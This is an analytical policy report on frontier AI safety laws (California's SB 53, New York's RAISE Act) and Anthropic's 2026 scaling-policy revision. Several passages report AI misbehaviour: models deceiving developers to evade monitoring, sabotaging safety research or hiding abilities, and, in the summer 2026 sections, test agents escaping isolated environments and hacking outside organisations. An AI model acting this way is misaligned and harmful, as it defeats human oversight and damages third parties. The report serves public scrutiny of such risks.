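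A model can also be dangerous before its release, while only the company's staff are using it. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of this risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries stay confidential.

Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

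- harm that results from a catastrophic risk
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out

Only the last of these can occur without anyone suffering harm.

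SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must explain the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years. Unlike the EU's AI Office, no Californian agency automatically receives an unredacted framework.

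SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, and SB 53 does not protect contractors who test models.

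Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and the penalty clause covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for them if they don't.

### A promise that a developer wants to drop

A large developer might promise in its published framework that, before releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, it will have outside experts spend 100 hours trying to get that help despite the model's safeguards. It would release the model only if they failed. If a new model has this capability and a rival is about to release a similar one, the company might want to skip the test.

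A developer can lawfully skip a test required by its framework if it changes the framework first. Suppose it adopts a version without the test on 1 March and releases the model on 2 March. With the release, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It then has until 31 March to publish the new framework and a justification for the change. No official has to approve the justification, and it would be enough to say that competitors were moving faster, provided that was true.

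The company would be liable if it instead released the model on 1 March and changed the framework on 2 March, because the release would have broken the framework that applied at the time. It would also be liable if it changed the framework first but did not publish the new version until 15 April. If it justified the change by citing tests it had never run, it would have made a false statement.

Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as large. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a court might find more than one in the same release.

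The wording of the statute does not settle which version binds the company between 1 March and the day it publishes the new one. The company could argue that its new framework applied immediately. The Attorney General could reply that a company must both publish and comply with its framework, so the published version should bind it until a new one appears. If the company is right, the public could rely for almost a month on a framework that no longer binds the company.

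A company can further limit its freedom to change its framework. The framework must describe how the company updates it, so if it required board approval for any change, a change without that approval would be a breach. A company could also promise 60 days' notice before weakening a safeguard, and the state could then enforce the notice period. SB 53 does not require any such promise.

SB 53 only partly answers the economists' concern about withdrawn promises. It lets a company drop a safeguard but makes the withdrawal public, which gives people who want a stricter law a chance to campaign for one sooner.

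### From the California Report to the final bill

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics to recommend how the state should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published its findings in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

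In passages that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the group argued that AI companies know more than anyone else about their models' abilities and risks. Anthropic had made the same point in 2024 to argue that companies should choose the contents of their safety protocols. The group instead argued that developers should disclose the risks, the safeguards, and the reasoning that connected them. It cited the example of tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about lung cancer. The group also emphasised independent evaluation of companies' safety protocols.

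If a scaling policy is voluntary, a company can release a model without following it, which could be dangerous without breaking any law. An employee who reported this might not be protected, because many whistleblower protections apply only to reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 closes this gap for the employees it covers by making it illegal for a large developer to violate its own safety framework.

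The committee had at first gone further. According to an earlier California State Assembly analysis, its amendments required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0. Later amendments then narrowed it:

| Earlier version | Final law |
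|---|---|
| Annual independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Developers count as large above $100 million in revenue | Above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty of $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors have whistleblower protection | They do not |
| Risk assessments of internal use are public | Confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services |
| The Attorney General can adjust which developers the law covers | The Department of Technology can only recommend changes |

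Other amendments limited some kinds of critical safety incident to cases of actual harm, and exempted false statements made in good faith. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection states that these changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the law. The link between industry pressure and a weaker text is therefore much better documented in California than in the EU.

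The committee's unanimous vote suggests strong political support, yet the bill still lost its audits. This counts against Karnofsky's prediction that legislators would treat an industry-backed scheme as a minimum when support was strong. But the bill also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed SB 1047, so legislators may have given up provisions that could have passed the legislature but that he would not have signed.

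The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, sent legislators a joint letter opposing the bill. In the passages that the committee quotes, they objected to the fines, the reporting deadlines, the risk to trade secrets and the special rules for whistleblowers. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. In 2024 the Chamber had cited voluntary commitments as a reason to reject legislation, but the quoted passages do not make that argument.

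Opponents did not object to requiring large developers to publish a framework, much as supporters of scaling policies had hoped. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) quotes Wiener as saying that the opposition showed the legislation was "actually doing something". The objections suggest that its effect came mainly from the deadlines, fines and protections for employees.

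### Anthropic, OpenAI and regulatory capture

Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. It argued that these practices should be compulsory because, without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might weaken their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic, which had published the first responsible scaling policy, was therefore arguing against relying on such policies alone.

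The final law is close to what Anthropic had requested during the fight over SB 1047. Companies choose the contents of their frameworks, and the state can fine them only for failing to publish or follow the required documents, making false statements, or failing to report incidents. SB 53 also gives companies 15 days to report incidents, as Anthropic had asked.

The matching reporting period is better evidence of influence than a shared belief in transparency would be, because it is a specific detail, but it is not proof. The EU's Code also allows 15 days for some incidents, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection names the EU AI Act, SB 1047 and the California Report as the bill's inspirations. SB 53 is also weaker on liability than Anthropic's proposal, since it omits the proposed rule on liability after a catastrophe, although other liability laws still apply.

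OpenAI had wanted California to count signing the EU's Code as compliance, but the Legislature adopted only a loosely related provision. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal standard instead of California's incident-reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer cannot satisfy SB 53 just by signing the Code, though it could presumably reuse much of the framework it wrote for the EU.

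Accounts of OpenAI's position on the bill differ. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says the company had opposed SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates that opposition to 2024, which fits SB 1047 but not SB 53, a 2025 bill. The committee's September 2025 list of supporters and opponents does not include OpenAI.

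One reading of Remmelt Ellen's earlier charge of regulatory capture is that large AI companies use regulation to burden smaller rivals. SB 53 is a poor tool for this because it places no developer duties on companies below its computing threshold and only light ones on frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue. The business associations complained that the law exempted too many small developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful model. The California Report had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

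Capture can also mean that the leading companies' own practices become the legal standard, and the evidence for this is much better. Anthropic described the law as formalising existing practice, and the legislature removed the audits, which would have gone beyond that practice. Still, companies now risked a penalty for ignoring their policies, which they had previously been free to do.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

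Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the law, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The complaint, which Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that had reached the "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

At that threshold, the framework called for safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had said in the model's safety report that it needed the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity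 in the rules before the release.

The dispute shows a problem with enforcing a framework that the company wrote for itself. If the framework is ambiguous, the company can use the ambiguity as a defence, so a lawyer might advise it to write vaguely. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's requirement that a protocol be specific enough for outsiders to check.

OpenAI's explanation also raises the worked example's question of whether it only clarified what the framework had always meant or narrowed the promise. A clarification would have left the company with nothing to change. Narrowing the promise may have been a "material modification", a term the statute does not define, and such a modification requires the company to publish a new framework and a justification.

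Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its Claude models had broken out of tests and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget.

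SB 53 probably did not require either company to report these events. The attacks apparently caused no deaths or injuries, and would have counted as harm from a catastrophic risk only if they had caused more than $1 billion of damage or hurt more than 50 people. The best argument for a duty to report is the rule on deceptive models, but the state would have to show that a model had used deception against its own developer, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Breaking into another company's computers does not necessarily meet that description.

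Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also reports that the law sets a high threshold for what companies must report. The 2025 amendments helped raise it by limiting some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and in November a panel of experts recommended cutting the 15-day reporting period to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

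The public cannot use state records to find out whether either company filed a report anyway, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries of the reports each year from 2027, but these may not reveal which company an incident involved.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, and to improve cybersecurity throughout a model's development. These would be substantive duties, so the request is evidence against Campos's prediction that developers would push for weak rules. The evidence is modest, because OpenAI made the request after a highly public failure, when stricter rules were already likely.

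### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, already had some power over OpenAI's safety practices because he had approved the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reported in September that he had opened an investigation into the attack.

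Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of failing to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more often than it had publicly disclosed. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and discouraged employees from speaking up. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

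OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. It said it had cooperated with Bonta's office and would continue to. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The CBS News and KPBS reports do not mention SB 53 among the grounds for the suit. The Unfair Competition Law forbids illegal business practices, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support the claim. But Bonta's central complaint is that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and SB 53 imposes no general duty to test safely. To rely on SB 53, he would have had to find a promise in OpenAI's own framework that the company had broken.

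The available remedies also differ. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants to require OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, and is seeking $2,500 per violation. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a single violation, the penalties Bonta is seeking would total $200,000, although the state is also seeking damages. SB 53's enforcement clause, however, does not provide for court orders that would make a company change how it tests its models.

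### The Carnegie Endowment's study

Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too early to judge SB 53, which had been in force for a month. In November the Carnegie Endowment published a long guide to implementing it, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer. The study presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which legislators may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. The law is supposed to help by producing evidence that later laws can use.

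On this view, SB 53 can reasonably leave so much to companies as long as the state learns from their disclosures and acts on them. This resembles Hubinger's prediction that a modest early law would make better laws easier to pass. The study calls the law a critical first step and identifies decisions that will affect how much the state learns, including how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort through information about incidents. It also says California must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The summer's break-ins show why, since companies could repeatedly lose control of a model without a clear duty to report it.

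Ziosi and the other writers were close to their subject. Singer was an author of the California Report, and Cuéllar, who also wrote the study, had been one of the report's leaders. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI, and one of the writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services. According to the study, which discloses these moves, all three did their work on it before moving. The moves are not evidence of bias, but they show that only a small group of people advises on frontier AI law, works for the companies and enforces the rules.

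The study describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government the power to verify their claims. The enacted text supports the first part of that description better than the second. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model, order an audit or demand the full results behind a summary.

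## New York's RAISE Act

New York was the first state to copy California's SB 53, but its legislature had already passed a stricter bill. In June 2025 both houses approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature replace most of its text with SB 53's, and the new text left out the ban.

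### The bill of June 2025

Alex Bores, an Assembly member and former software engineer, sponsored the bill with state senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that he did so because companies were failing to live up to the spirit of their 2023 White House commitments by skipping safety checks and releasing models without public safety reports. Business groups had cited the same commitments in 2024 as a reason to reject SB 1047.

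As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, as SB 1047 had. It also covered smaller models that a company trained on a frontier model's output, if the training cost more than $5 million. The bill applied to any company that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, whatever its revenue.

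Before deploying a model, a developer had to publish and implement a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked. SB 53 sets no such standard for the contents of a framework. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by biological or similar weapons or by a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

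Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit among the bill's requirements, but the text that passed does not require one.

### The rule against releasing a dangerous model

The release rule, a single sentence, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

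This prohibition came closer than any other in the American bills to the stop condition in the early scaling policies. SB 1047 had a similar prohibition, but its final version allowed fines for unsafe conduct only after harm or when a threat was imminent. New York's Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one before any harm occurred, and could have asked a court for an order against the developer. Anthropic had urged California to give up this kind of enforcement.

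The rule did not forbid training, which Anthropic's first policy could do. But it defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so it would also have barred a company from using a dangerous model internally for any other purpose.

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can help a novice make a biological weapon and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. The June bill would have required the company to hold the model back until better safeguards made the remaining risk reasonable. SB 53 lets the company release the model if its own framework allows this and it publishes a summary of the test results.

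Under the rule, a developer could have defended itself by showing that the risk was reasonable. The Future of Privacy Forum's description of the rule as "strict liability" is therefore misleading, because that term usually means liability without fault. But it was uncertain what counted as reasonable. AI Alliance (2025), an association whose members include Meta and IBM, complained to legislators about vague standards. It argued that developers who publish their models' weights cannot foresee or control what others do with them, and that the bill would amount to "a de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York.

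The bill partly addressed this objection. If another person caused the harm, it counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented it. The Alliance considered these concepts untested. That criticism was fair for a model anyone can download and modify, and the first developer sued would have had little precedent to rely on.

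### How the governor rewrote the bill

A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. The governor signs the original, and legislators pass the agreed changes, called chapter amendments, in their next session. Governor Hochul received the RAISE Act only in early December, almost six months after it passed (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*).

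Hochul's office sent the sponsors its proposed edits on 9 December. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that the edits replaced the original text with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53. The new version had no rule on releasing models, allowed 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, and capped fines at $1 million. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, quotes a source who described the message to legislators as "Take it or leave it."

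Legislators still recovered some ground over the next ten days (City & State, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, and the legislature enacted the agreement the following March.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Agreement of December 2025 | Amendments of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | A protocol with protections that appropriately reduce the risk | A framework describing in detail how the developer handles risks | The same, on ten subjects, and the developer must follow it |
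| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No rule | No rule |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some warning signs | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, but mostly only after harm |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supervision | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same office, with power to make rules; the Attorney General sues |

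Hochul had signed the June text itself, which was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March. Going by those dates, the release rule was apparently in force for eight days before the amendments repealed it and postponed the act to 2027.

### What the amended act requires

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adopts California's definition of a large developer, including its $500 million revenue threshold. It also copies California's rule on changing a framework, so a company could still remove an inconvenient promise just before releasing a model.

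SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to each subject, while New York's law requires them to describe in detail how they handle it. The difference could matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because a vague framework might itself violate New York's law.

The 72-hour deadline is a smaller gain than it looks, because the amendments took their definition of a critical safety incident from California. The deadline runs from when a developer has reason to believe that such an incident has occurred. Under the June bill, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Now the developer has to report the theft only if it causes death or injury. A spokesman for Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that the original wording was meant to close this loophole in California's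 law.

The June bill also covered a model that acted on its own in a way no user had requested, again if this was evidence of increased risk. Under that bill, New York would have had a good argument that OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Under the amended definition, New York would face the same difficulties as California, and its shorter deadline would not help if the developer did not have to report the incident.

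New York's new office has more power than its Californian counterpart. It can make rules to implement the act and require more reporting, including copies of companies' frameworks. Large developers must pay for its work.

They must also file a statement identifying their main owners before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, or face a fine of $1,000 a day. The amended act thus requires companies to file the required paperwork before deploying a model, but does not prohibit them from deploying an unreasonably dangerous one.

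### Who wanted the release rule removed

The removal came from Hochul's office. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that her staff had insisted on following California and that the sponsors had been unable to persuade them otherwise.

In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In her press release, reproduced in the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, she praised the agreement for creating a "unified benchmark" with California. She did not mention the release rule in either explanation.

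The complaint about specificity fits a rule that depends on the word "unreasonable". But the text Hochul chose instead is hardly more specific, because it lets every company set its own capability thresholds. She could have proposed a more precise rule, such as one that names capabilities a released model must not have.

Governor Hochul's wish for a common standard is an even weaker reason for dropping the release rule. California's SB 53 does not require anyone to release a model, so a developer could have obeyed both that law and New York's rule.

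### The lobbying

NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, had asked for a veto of the entire RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, a trade group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York by October 2025. According to Transformer, it also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills, including nearly $60,000 on Google ads shown more than six million times.

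NetChoice and the Network turned to the governor after failing to stop the bill in the legislature, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025), also from Bloomberg Government, reports that Hochul's edits would have removed key provisions that the industry opposed.

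Accounts differ on how closely the edits followed the wishes of Tech:NYC, the local industry association. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, notes that a Tech:NYC representative had said the group wanted the act to resemble California's law more closely. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording and Hochul went further than the group had asked.

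Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, had also held recent fundraisers for Hochul. Bores had co-hosted one too, and it raised about $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions. The timing and content of her edits make industry influence likely, but they don't show which group, if any, asked her to drop the release rule.

The positions of individual developers are less clear. Bores had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies, and he said some responded with "very substantive engagement". He complained mainly about Californian venture capital groups, which had declined to comment on the drafts and then spent money against the bill. Meta belonged to the AI Alliance, but an association's letter does not necessarily express the view of every member.

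The Alliance's letter does not cite scaling policies or the White House commitments as a reason to reject the bill. It comes closest when it warns that new paperwork would distract companies from their "existing risk identification and mitigation efforts". The argument that did succeed in New York relied on California's SB 53, which Bores said some in the industry had tried to treat as the ceiling for AI safety rules.

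Karnofsky predicted that well-supported legislators would treat an industry-backed scheme as a minimum, and New York is a harder test of that prediction than California. The RAISE Act passed both houses, polls put public support at 84%, and 73 of the 79 letters legislators received were in favour, according to San Francisco Public Press. The legislators behaved as Karnofsky had predicted, but the governor, who faced re-election and well-funded opponents, did not.

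### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors, set out to defeat him. Its first advertisement attacked the RAISE Act the same week Hochul proposed her edits. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed, from a "gut reaction", that the committee had scared the governor.

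*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the committee had spent $7.6 million against Bores by mid-June. The committee said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to support him. Their spending does not show that Anthropic supported the release rule, which was no longer in the act by then.

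Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June, by 35% to 39% with most votes counted. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that final spending against him was more than $8 million, and that groups that favoured AI safety rules spent well over twice as much supporting him.

The result is poor evidence that the industry's money beat Bores. Lasher had worked for Hochul and the retiring congressman, and both endorsed him. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to support Lasher. Some observers thought the attacks had only made Bores better known.

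Bores had warned that the spending would deter other politicians from regulating AI. It could do this even if it won few votes, because legislators might fear becoming the next target. But it did not deter legislators in Illinois, who passed their own frontier AI bill in May 2026, while the campaign was under way.

### Where the act stands

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In September 2026 Hochul announced that large developers would have to register from November, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). She also said the state was considering emergency mechanisms to isolate or shut down an out-of-control model.

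The state has since opened its registration website, and large developers have until 1 January to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the supervising body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), to review companies' frameworks. California's SB 53 does not provide for such technical help.

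National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The Department of Financial Services has also issued guidance setting quarterly deadlines for companies to submit summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The act's framework and reporting duties have not begun, so no developer can have broken them yet. The act could still face a challenge as part of the federal effort to displace state AI laws.

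In May 2026 Gounardes introduced a bill to strengthen the act. The bill, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would require DIGIT to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", which would partly restore the purpose of the release rule. Hubinger had predicted that a modest law would make a better one easier to pass, but introducing a bill is only the first step towards that.

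### A tested model or a weaker law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Hochul proposed copying it, so she could not have chosen its text for its record as a law. Developers did have experience of publishing and applying their own frameworks. That experience supports requiring them to have one, but it is little evidence of whether the requirement is enough without a release rule.

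The amended act also repeats, almost word for word, California's finding that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted frontier AI frameworks, though the repetition may show only that New York's drafters copied California's text.

Hochul seems to have reduced a stronger law to roughly what leading developers had accepted in California, after which the sponsors won back a few improvements. This supports the weak form of the critics' claim, though scaling policies influenced the outcome mainly through SB 53. There is little sign that the policies made a law seem unnecessary.

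According to Mondaq, Illinois has adopted New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which likewise starts once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Both states therefore went further than SB 53 on incident reporting, even though New York had treated SB 53 as the upper limit for rules on releasing dangerous models.

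## Anthropic's 2026 revision of its scaling policy

California and New York built their laws around frameworks that developers write for themselves, so the laws depend heavily on what developers are willing to promise. On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic weakened its own promises in version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which no longer implies that the company will pause on its own if it cannot make a model safe. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR frame the idea of scaling policies and now worked for Anthropic, led the rewrite. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) explains the changes and gives a supporter's detailed account of what scaling policies did and did not achieve in law.

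### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, not just one. If one careful company stopped developing AI while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

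Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans, which it intends to carry out whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for every developer. Anthropic will promote the recommendations by example and by lobbying, but does not commit to following them if other developers do not.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as the present ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
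| A model helps expert teams to make new weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Apply the present safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat |
| A widely trusted model sabotages safety work or other sensitive work | Report on the model's abilities and on how the company monitors it | A strong argument that the model will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
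| A model could squeeze two years of AI progress into one | Security research, full logs of critical development work, tests of the model's behaviour, and reports with outside review | A strong argument that neither a leading state nor a company insider could use the model to cause a catastrophe |

In the last row, Anthropic's own plan lists work it will do, while the recommendation sets a level of safety to reach. Reaching it would probably require security good enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic's previous policy reserved roughly that standard for a later tier of its own commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance institute GovAI, points out that the standard now appears only among the recommendations. The paper also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use.

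Without explanation, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with cyber operations, which it had previously listed as a danger it was still assessing. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice cover all three, so on these risks the law requires more than the policy that Anthropic says informed it. Five months after the revision, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations.

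### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic had described its earlier policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The commitment always had an exception, which in the first version covered only an extreme emergency. The second version broadened it so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to regulate.

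Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could loosen them if its rivals lagged behind. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. An appendix to the policy sets out three situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
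- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument. It will delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs.
- A competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" refers to the last row of the table, a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

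Suppose Anthropic has such a model, is eight months ahead of its nearest rival, and needs a year to make the model safe. The first promise would hold it back for less than eight months, because its lead shrinks while it waits. Anthropic could then go ahead with the safety work unfinished if even one rival lacked strong safeguards or was too secretive for Anthropic to judge. So no promise to delay applies in a close race against a careless company, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

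A law could close this gap by requiring every developer to make a strong argument for safety before going ahead. The second promise would then apply, and Anthropic would have to delay too. Karnofsky saw the appendix as a signal of intentions and expected it to do little good or harm. In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this puts no pressure on the company to pause if it would rather continue.

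### Goals and reports

Anthropic replaced the stop condition with two kinds of publication. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on. One goal is to develop automated methods of attacking its own safeguards that outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Another is to propose a "regulatory ladder", a set of laws that become stricter as the risk grows. Anthropic may revise the goals, but says it will try not to weaken one merely because the company cannot meet it.

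By 2 April Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching its "moonshot" research projects on security and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both are easy to verify, but starting a research project does not by itself make a model harder to steal. Anthropic has since replaced the research goal with more detailed ones.

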